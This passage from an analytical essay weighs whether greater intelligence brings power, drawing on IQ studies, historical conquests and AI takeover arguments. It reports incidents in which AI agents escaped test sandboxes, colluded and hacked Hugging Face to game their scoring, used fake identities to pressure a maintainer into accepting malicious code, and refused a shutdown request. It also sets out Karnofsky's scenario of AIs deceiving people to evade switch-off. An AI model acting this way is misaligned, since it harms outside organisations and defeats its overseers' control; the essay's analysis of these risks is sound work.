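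The plateau may also be specific to the Swedish data. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö looked for it in similar Finnish records and found that average scores rose more steeply near the top of the earnings range. Among the top 1% of earners, 29% had the highest of the nine possible scores. He and two colleagues later found the same pattern in Norway. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had the lowest scores.

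Terviö could not explain the difference between the two countries. He suggested that they might count business income differently, or that some future high earners in Sweden had not taken the test seriously. Even in Finland, the average score among the top 1% of earners was only at the 80th percentile, so about a fifth of the men tested scored higher than that.

### What a weak correlation can hide

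Researchers usually summarise such links with a correlation, which is 0 when two traits have no straight-line relation and 1 when they rise together perfectly. One review of many studies put the correlation between leaders' intelligence and how effective they seem to others at 0.17. If both traits follow the usual bell curve and $r$ is the correlation, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen leaders will also be the more effective with probability

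$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

With $r = 0.17$ this is about 55%, only five percentage points better than a coin toss. With $r = 0.5$ it would be 67%.

A correlation also depends on how much the people in a sample differ. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but it is a poor guide to which professionals score most, because nearly all of them are tall. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If selection for a job halves the spread of intelligence, a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population falls to about 0.28 among those who have the job. Low correlations among chief executives or generals may therefore understate how much intelligence matters in the whole population.

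Those who expect an AI takeover apply the same reasoning to the whole human species. Yudkowsky has long argued that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. People have much the same brains, so differences other than intelligence decide which of them gets ahead, just as height rarely decides a fight between two men but does decide one between a man and a toddler. If the correlation of 0.17 held linearly far beyond the human range, a leader ten standard deviations more intelligent than another would be the more effective one about 89% of the time.

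This reply shows that data on people can't rule out a strong effect of intelligence at larger gaps, but it doesn't establish one. Nobody can observe two people 150 IQ points apart, and the IQ scale has no clear meaning that far up because it ranks people against other people. The trend seen among people also might not stay linear at larger gaps.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that it does bend. In his model, a leader can get through only to people who are at most one standard deviation less intelligent than she is, while anyone more intelligent may challenge her. Let $z$ be her lead over the group's average in standard deviations, and $\Phi(z)$ the share of the group below her. Her influence is then the share who can follow her minus the share who can criticise her:

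$$\big[\Phi(z)-\Phi(z-1)\big] - \big[1-\Phi(z)\big].$$

This is greatest at $z = \tfrac12 + \ln 2 \approx 1.19$, or an IQ of about 119 in a group that averages 100. If a leader is three standard deviations above the average, only about 2% of the group would be close enough in IQ to follow her.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this on middle managers in multinational companies. Subordinates, colleagues and superiors rated 379 managers, 171 of whom had IQ scores. Ratings for qualities such as inspiring people and setting strategy rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The model had predicted a peak at about 124, because the managers' staff were probably a little above average in IQ. The difference between the predicted and observed peaks was small enough to be chance.

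The sample was small, and IQ explained only about 4% of the differences in ratings. The ratings also measure how leaders come across, which can differ from how well they perform. Antonakis and colleagues mention that more brilliant American presidents seem to have performed better in office but won elections by narrower margins.

Simonton's model also assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say. An AI system that can explain the same plan to a professor and to a ten-year-old might not have this problem. The experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters suggest that AI systems are already good at communicating with ordinary listeners.

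### Authority, trust and automated firms

Dwarkesh Patel found that his own broad definition of intelligence would make Stalin a genius. He thinks people misunderstand where power comes from. Games like Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning, but he argues that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and he would lose that power if they stopped, however clever he was.

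Patel suggests that extreme power may be even less related to abstract intelligence than to height. The Swedish figures for chief executives count against this, since the written test had more than twice as much weight as height. But they support his broader point, because the interview mattered more than either, and it covered qualities that make people willing to follow someone.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ predicts a person's income only modestly but that a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well it fares. The national averages are weak evidence because many come from small or unrepresentative samples. Better schooling, nutrition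 and health also raise test scores, so prosperity may cause high scores as much as it results from them. Trevithick's example doesn't depend on these averages, because Britain could have had many engineers without being a more intelligent nation.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than one AI to outthink the rest of the world. A firm staffed by AI systems might do accounts more cheaply, win its rivals' customers, and spend the profits on computers to run more copies of its best worker. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone. Patel's conclusion is a version of the selection claim.

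A reader of the essay objected that a single AI system is already a group, because it can copy itself and pass on memories directly. The copies would also communicate more easily with each other than with people. This is a good answer to Patel's argument about collaboration, because a million copies could write software or run a firm together without first earning each other's trust, if they had the same goals.

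But the objection doesn't account for authority. A million copies of a stranger have no more right to command the police than one stranger. They would have to win people's trust, control enough machines to do without people, or work through someone who already holds office, as royal favourites and private secretaries have done. Automated firms would also have human owners and would depend, at first, on courts to enforce their contracts. That would give people some control, as long as the owners and courts didn't leave their own decisions to the same systems.

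### Do intelligent groups cooperate better?

Patel says that more intelligent societies cooperate more. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested a small-scale version of this claim in an experiment published in 2019. They gave volunteers a reasoning test, split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them the basis for the split, and had them play repeated games for money. One game was a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

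| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 each | Player 12, partner 50 |
| Player defects | Player 50, partner 12 | 25 each |

After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects, and always defects after that. A player who always cooperates can expect $4 \times 48 = 192$ points, while one who defects from the start can expect $50 + 3 \times 25 = 125$. Defecting gains 2 points in the first round but loses 69 on average in later rounds.

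Groups with high and low intelligence scores cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation then rose among the high scorers and fell among the low scorers. Intelligence made much less difference in games without a conflict between immediate and later gains. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only temporarily. In a follow-up published in 2022, the same economists found that lower-scoring players cooperated more in mixed groups than among themselves.

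These results support the idea that intelligence tends to help groups work together, but they don't show whom an intelligent agent will work with. AI systems might cooperate with each other at people's expense, or they might keep to a profitable arrangement with people. Cooperating earns more points only because the partner can retaliate. If the partner always cooperated, a player could expect 200 points from always defecting and 192 from cooperating, so an intelligent player who cared only about points would defect.

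### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 essay called *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, collected three historical cases in which a tiny force took control of a large state. The conquerors had a very small share of the world's resources, and he considers their technology and cunning better than their opponents', but not vastly better. They knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. He argues that their success makes it less far-fetched that an AI system could take over from a small start.

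Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and within months had seized Moctezuma, the ruler of the Aztec Empire, in his own capital. In 1520 the city's people drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Cortés returned the next year and took the city after a siege of nearly three months.

By then Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, had joined Cortés, and other cities had followed. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of local soldiers. The historian Matthew Restall calls these allies "invisible warriors" because popular accounts leave them out. Smallpox had also reached the capital in 1520 and killed many of its people, including Moctezuma's successor.

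Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, in 1532. The Inca army camped nearby had, at a rough guess, 40,000 soldiers. By Lanchester's square law, each of Pizarro's men would have had to be worth more than 50,000 Inca soldiers to win an open battle. Pizarro instead invited Atahualpa to a meeting and captured him in an ambush, while most of the ruler's attendants were unarmed. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and several peoples who resented Inca rule sided with the Spaniards. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

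The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque matters most to Kokotajlo's argument because new diseases can't explain his success. People around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. With a few ships and about 500 men, Afonso forced the rich port of Hormuz to submit in 1507, and he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. But his captains deserted him at Hormuz, and he didn't secure the city until 1515. At Goa he needed help from a local naval commander, Timoji, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. He won a chain of ports and considerable power over shipping but didn't conquer the large states inland.

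When readers stressed the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that such takeovers may require a time of chaos. He withdrew this qualification after reading more history. It seems right for Mexico and Peru, where epidemics or civil war had weakened the state before it fell. It fits Afonso less well, though he too exploited quarrels between local rulers.

### How typical were these conquests?

The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the European conquests in the Americas were exceptional. In his account, Europeans had no general military advantage over the major powers of Asia and Africa between about 1500 and 1800. They could trade and build forts there largely because those powers cared more about land than about the sea, and because Europeans usually deferred to them. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost,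 and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine. The Chinese commander Koxinga captured the Dutch colony on Taiwan in 1662.

Sharman also doubts that war reliably selects the best methods. A ruler fights only a few major wars, and each outcome has so many causes that it is hard to tell which weapon or tactic mattered. Badly organised states can survive for centuries. This counts against a strict version of the selection claim, although a company that can test two AI systems on a million customers learns much faster than a ruler can from a few wars.

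Failed expeditions are easier to forget than successful ones. Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survivors reached Mexico, eight years later. The Spaniards did not conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. Such failures don't refute Kokotajlo, who claims only that small forces can occasionally win, but they do mean that three successes can't be used to estimate how often an attempt would work.

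None of these conquests shows that one people was more intelligent than another. The invaders had steel weapons, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Spaniards had learned methods of conquest in the Caribbean. They also arrived at a lucky time. The Incas adapted quickly once they knew what they were facing, and during the revolt of 1536 some of them fought on captured horses with Spanish weapons. Luck and technology could give a small force victory over equally intelligent opponents, so the conquests are not evidence for the contest claim.

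The conquests are better evidence that a newcomer with few resources can still win, because it can recruit the enemies of whoever is in charge. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to help Cortés against a dangerous neighbour, and the Spanish crown rewarded them with privileges, but they couldn't make the Spaniards leave afterwards. An AI system could offer its help to one side in a rivalry between companies or governments, and people would then face the same problem.

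## Observations of deployed AI systems

Deployed AI systems already deal with customers, programmers and other companies' computers. The most capable ones write code and find flaws in software faster than almost anyone, but they also make mistakes that a new shop assistant would avoid. Because the systems observed so far are better than people at some skills and worse at others, nobody has yet seen what happens when people try to stop a system that is better than them at everything.

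### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025 Anthropic let one of its AI models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office chat system, while people from the safety company Andon Labs filled the fridge.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius did some of this work well, but the shop lost money. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods. One customer asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when nearly all its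 customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Claudius gave customers the bargains they wanted, and they didn't need to know more about retail than it did to get them. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. If so, the losses are only partly evidence about its ability, because a shopkeeper who would rather please customers than make a profit will lose money however clever he is.

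Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, covers a second phase in which weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given Claudius customer records, a web browser and the purchase cost of each item. One of the most useful changes was telling Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because all these changes happened over the same months, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence and how much from better procedures.

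Anthropic also put a second AI agent in charge as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

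In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom use the shop for three weeks. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, nearly 70 journalists tried to outwit Claudius. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it to embrace communism, after which it announced a free-for-all. Another cited a company rule he had made up, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It bought a PlayStation and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The improved version with the chief executive held out for a while, until a journalist presented forged board papers suspending the chief executive's powers. Everything then became free again, and Andon Labs eventually shut the shop down.

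The journalists benefited from their numbers as well as their cunning. Even if Claudius had a 99% chance of turning down each improper request, it would have only about a 13% chance of turning down 200 in a row.

By June 2026 Andon Labs had moved on to an AI-managed shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, both of which employ people for the physical work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that humans could run the vending machine much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, and he offered no accounts as evidence. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested the agent, it rejected a forged letter, which suggests that it had become harder to fool. However, one letter is a much milder test than three weeks in a hostile newsroom. The agent lost track of several orders when dozens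 arrived together, and it recorded some goods as bought when it hadn't bought them.

One of the journalists asked the agent to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. This is weak evidence of a wish to survive, because the journalist wasn't the agent's owner, and a human shopkeeper wouldn't close the shop at a customer's request either.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

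In a more serious case, in July 2026, AI agents escaped from the isolated computers on which OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

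OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks and sought Hugging Face's data to help them trick the program that scored their answers.

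The agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. This supports the suggestion that copies of an AI system can cooperate without first earning each other's trust. But the agents also duplicated and interfered with each other's work.

The agents' judgement was much worse than their hacking. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found those answers. OpenAI says that none of their efforts against Hugging Face improved their scores.

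The agents' behaviour partly fits the thesis of instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might help the group. During the busiest period, more than 90% of the agents in contact with the group soon joined the attack. Others refused because they judged it unethical, even though the agents all ran on the same few models and the conditions strongly encouraged cheating.

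Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached internal datasets and passwords, but that the company found no sign they had altered its public models or datasets. The company later reconstructed the incident and found that the intruders had opened five datasets belonging to customers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected its own customers' data.

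Hugging Face discovered the break-in within days and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. But the agents had sent their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and one team at OpenAI had seen some of the activity by late May. The managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July didn't know how significant it was. They had the affected system rebuilt by 8 July, and the agents were using it to communicate again the same day.

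Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the test runs and locked away the research model. It also paused part of the training of its latest models. Hugging Face closed the gaps in its defences, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the police.

Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. An AI-assisted monitoring system detected the attack, and AI agents sorted through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. This fits Boudry's expectation that people would have tame AI systems on their side, but some of those systems weren't available when Hugging Face needed them. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company had to use a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

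### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had a similar problem during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

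In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. The project's maintainer decides which changes to accept, so the agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters in experiments, but participants had little reason to distrust the person they were chatting with. By contrast, a software maintainer expects some strangers to send bad code and can reject it without winning the argument. The AI agent could write code and messages quickly, but it had no authority over the project. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being watchful.

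AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse. Some of its instructions also led agents to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. In other runs, agents went beyond those limits even though they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed the situation was real.

### Later incidents

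In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had entered another organisation's systems without permission (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent is not the same as a successful attack. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and objects that the lawsuit singles it out for an industry-wide problem.

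The complaint also describes an agent that left its isolated computer during a training run on 20 September. The table compares the delays in that case with those in July.

| Incident | From the first unauthorised act to the alarm | From the alarm to the halt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, May to July | 68 days | OpenAI began stopping runs the same day |
| AISI's exercise, July | Up to 3 days | Within an hour |
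| OpenAI's training run, September (alleged) | Minutes | About 2 hours |

If the allegation is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing such behaviour, but still had no automatic means of stopping that run.

People can also blame AI for things it hasn't done. When computer failures hit Microsoft, an American bank and air traffic in November, the US homeland security secretary said that a technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. Investigations pointed instead to a software bug, a new router and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

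### Who was in control?

One reassuring reading of these cases is that people kept control even though they were worse at the task. Andon Labs could close the shop, and OpenAI and AISI could stop the runs, because they controlled the computers. The maintainer had final authority over the software project. The law allowed Hugging Face to go to the police and California to seek a court order against OpenAI. Nearly 70 journalists could keep trying until one of them succeeded.

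The failures in July were also partly failures to use existing controls. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring software it now uses would have raised the alarm more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

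On the alarming reading, systems far short of general superiority did real damage before their makers noticed. The agents benefited from their numbers, as the journalists had, because defenders who face thousands of attempts must stop every one. The trouble also sometimes subsided without people stepping in. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply by 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alarm, because many runs had ended and the agents had found little they could use. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

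Experts disagree about how much of this to blame on the systems. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, replies in effect that agents from several companies took routes nobody had authorised, even though those companies have a multibillion-dollar incentive to prevent it. Both points hold for the July incident, in which people chose the task and removed the safeguards but didn't choose Hugging Face as a target.

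The two readings are compatible because one concerns who ended up in control and the other concerns how much harm came first. Neither shows what would happen with a system better than people at everything. People prevailed partly because the systems were gullible, misjudged how their work would be scored, or failed to win a maintainer's trust. People couldn't count on a system that surpassed them at everything to fail in the same ways, since it would also be better than them at avoiding such failures.

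The damage doesn't show that such a system would win, either. OpenAI wasn't resisting its agents for most of the time they were active, because it didn't understand what they were doing. The agents were trying to get a passing score, not lasting control over anyone. Neither OpenAI nor AISI reports that agents prevented it from ending the runs once it decided to, but a system trying to keep running might have prepared for a shutdown.

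The public record is also a biased sample. Runs in which nothing goes wrong seldom make the news, though 112 of AISI's 122 runs went that way. An agent that did something forbidden and successfully hid it wouldn't be in the record, and a more capable system would presumably be better at hiding what it did.

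## What arguments for AI takeover need if there is no law

An argument for AI takeover needs a law only if its conclusion is that takeover must follow once machines are more intelligent than people. Most of the best-known arguments have weaker conclusions, either that takeover is likely or that AI systems could take over if they tried.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the first AI system to become far more intelligent than people might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Since such a system could dominate everyone else by definition, he has to show that some system would get that far ahead. He thinks this depends mainly on how quickly AI goes from human ability to far beyond it. If that took days, the leader's rivals would have little chance to catch up, but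 if it took decades, several projects would probably stay close together.

A simple calculation shows why speed matters so much. If one company is six months ahead and the capability of its systems doubles every year, they are about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' systems. If capability doubles every week, the same six months make them 67 million times as capable. (Nobody has a unit for capability, so the figures only illustrate how a fixed delay can become a huge gap.)

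A large lead doesn't force anyone to use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it didn't try to conquer the world. Bostrom suggests that an AI system might lack the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain a government, but whether it would try to dominate depends on its goals. His argument about those goals relies on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. He concludes that a "plausible default outcome" is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. This is a claim about probability, though he gives no figure, and people may be able to change a default.

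### A forecast without the moves

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far more confident. Its central claim, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is that AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth would end if they succeeded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the tone is blunt because MIRI believes what it says and thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear one.

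The book often limits its title's claim to machines built with methods like today's. With that condition, the claim is a forecast about one way of making AI, not a law about intelligence, because a machine built by better methods might be safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies train AI systems instead of writing the systems' goals directly, so the goals will differ from what anyone intended. In their view, almost any such goals would be easier to achieve without people using up land and energy, and people would lose the resulting conflict. Their main comparison is with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes. Yet very few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, as a reader commented on Astral Codex Ten.

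Many people ask how a smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's answer goes back to a 2008 essay about chess. A weak player who faces Kasparov can't predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does, but she can predict that he will win. This reasoning is sound. We know that an ice cube dropped into hot tea will melt, even though nobody can follow its molecules.

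But confidence about the ice cube rests on thermodynamics, and confidence about Kasparov rests on thousands of recorded games from an even start. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Predicting the winner also requires knowing the starting position, as the games Leela played without a queen showed. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably decline to say how an AI would win, but they still have to show that it could win from its starting position and that it would try to.

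Critics have objected mainly to the book's degree of certainty. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* finds the case plausible even if AI improves without a sudden jump, but sees no argument that makes it certain. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* argues that the years before superintelligence will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that people should focus on using them.

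The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a good outcome requires several things to go right, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them will. Racing to build superintelligence would then carry at least a 10% chance of ruin. For example, if five independent things each have a 95% chance of going right, there is a 23% chance that at least one goes wrong. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He is right about the book, but a 10% chance of ruin would still be an extraordinary risk.

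### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, the foundation director Holden Karnofsky considers AI systems that can do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer, and asks how many there would be. He doesn't assume that they will be more intelligent than people, and he sets aside what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", such as an overwhelming ability to hack computers or manipulate people.

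Training a large AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. If training takes $C$ operations and a copy needs $c$ operations per second, the computers used for training can afterwards run

$$N = \frac{C}{c\,t}$$

copies for $t$ seconds. Suppose that $C$ is $10^{30}$ and $c$ is $10^{14}$. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the company could run some 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

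Karnofsky answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the AI systems might first pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, where they could run computers out of reach. They might also make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. He admits that being "virtual" would make things harder, but doubts that it would stop them.

His argument concerns what could happen if AI systems coordinated to overthrow humanity. He assumes that they do and leaves the reasons for other essays. The argument doesn't depend on a law about intelligence, because the AI systems in it needn't be smarter than people.

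The assumption that AI systems would coordinate matters much more. Karnofsky argues that AI systems spread across many companies and governments wouldn't keep each other in check if they shared goals and joined forces, because only the totals on the human side and the AI side would count. This is correct if nearly all of them join, but some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. If a large share of AI systems stayed loyal to people, the totals would change greatly.

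### Six premises multiplied together

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits the argument into steps and gives each one a probability. He does not rest it on the comparison between humans and other species, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

The systems he has in mind are better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and all the premises concern the period up to 2070.

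| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until almost all people have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
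| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

We can use the chain to calculate how much a law would add. If the contest claim were a strict law, power-seeking systems that were more intelligent than people would always win, so the fifth probability would be 100% and the total about 13%. If the motive claim were a law instead, every such system would seek power, so the third and fourth probabilities would be 100% and the total about 20%. With both laws, the total would be 49%. These figures treat Carlsmith's systems as more intelligent than people in general, which he doesn't require. Even two strict laws wouldn't make catastrophe certain by 2070, because people might not build the systems. Without either law, the estimate is 5%, which is still far from zero.

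These figures are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Anyone who now considers the first two premises settled gets about 10% without changing his other four figures.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. The catastrophe could also happen in a way that skips one of the steps. Carlsmith discusses both problems and tries a version with only three premises. It again gives about 5%, though he admits that he was used to his original numbers by then. He adds that he mostly discusses these questions with people who already worry about them.

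Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise depends on how people would respond. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from the end of human control. He doesn't think it "at all a foregone conclusion" that systems seeking power on a large scale would succeed. Serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But developers who pay for safety may fall behind those who don't, and if AI improves very quickly, people will have less time to learn from each failure.

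### Handing over control piece by piece

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as AI systems replace people in one role after another, even without a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated betrayal.

One argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote, choose what to buy, and do work that the economy and the state can't function without. In the United States, pay for labour makes up around 60% of GDP and consumer spending around 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less to spend unless governments redistributed the profits. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

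Each change could make the next one harder to resist. People who lost their jobs might ask the state to protect them, but companies enriched by automation could spend money to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people become wealthier but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Making each AI system do what its developers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because those developers would face the same competitive pressure.

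This argument depends on the selection claim. In places Kulveit and colleagues put it almost as a law, writing that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". How quickly that happens depends on how much an organisation gains by removing people. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that keep people in charge and grow by 3% a year, and the other half consists of firms that let AI systems decide and grow by 8%. After 50 years, the firms with people in charge will make up about 9% of the economy, though nobody has attacked them. If the automated firms grow by only 4%, the firms with people in charge will still make up about 38%. A rule that every firm must keep people in charge would remove the difference, at least wherever governments enforced it.

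Oil-rich countries offer some evidence about governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. Many have been undemocratic, as Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning would predict. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that this too is a tendency rather than a law, and that strong institutions can withstand it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because millions of people who had lost their incomes could vote, strike or block new data centres while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people might act too late, because a growing economy can hide how much influence they have already lost.

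### Limits outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to keep control. They argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that "intelligence" is too slippery a concept to use in thinking about the dangers of AI. In their summary, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide it into capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's environment. For example, an AI system may draft contracts better than any lawyer and still have no authority to sign one.

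dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, identifies this as the heart of their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. Those people treat more capable systems as more powerful ones, more or less automatically, and so concentrate on keeping the systems' behaviour in line. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety depends more on institutions, incentives and regulation, which decide how much power a capable system gets.

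*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the argument that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a drug that an AI system invents in an hour still has to go through years of trials. The paper also argues that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

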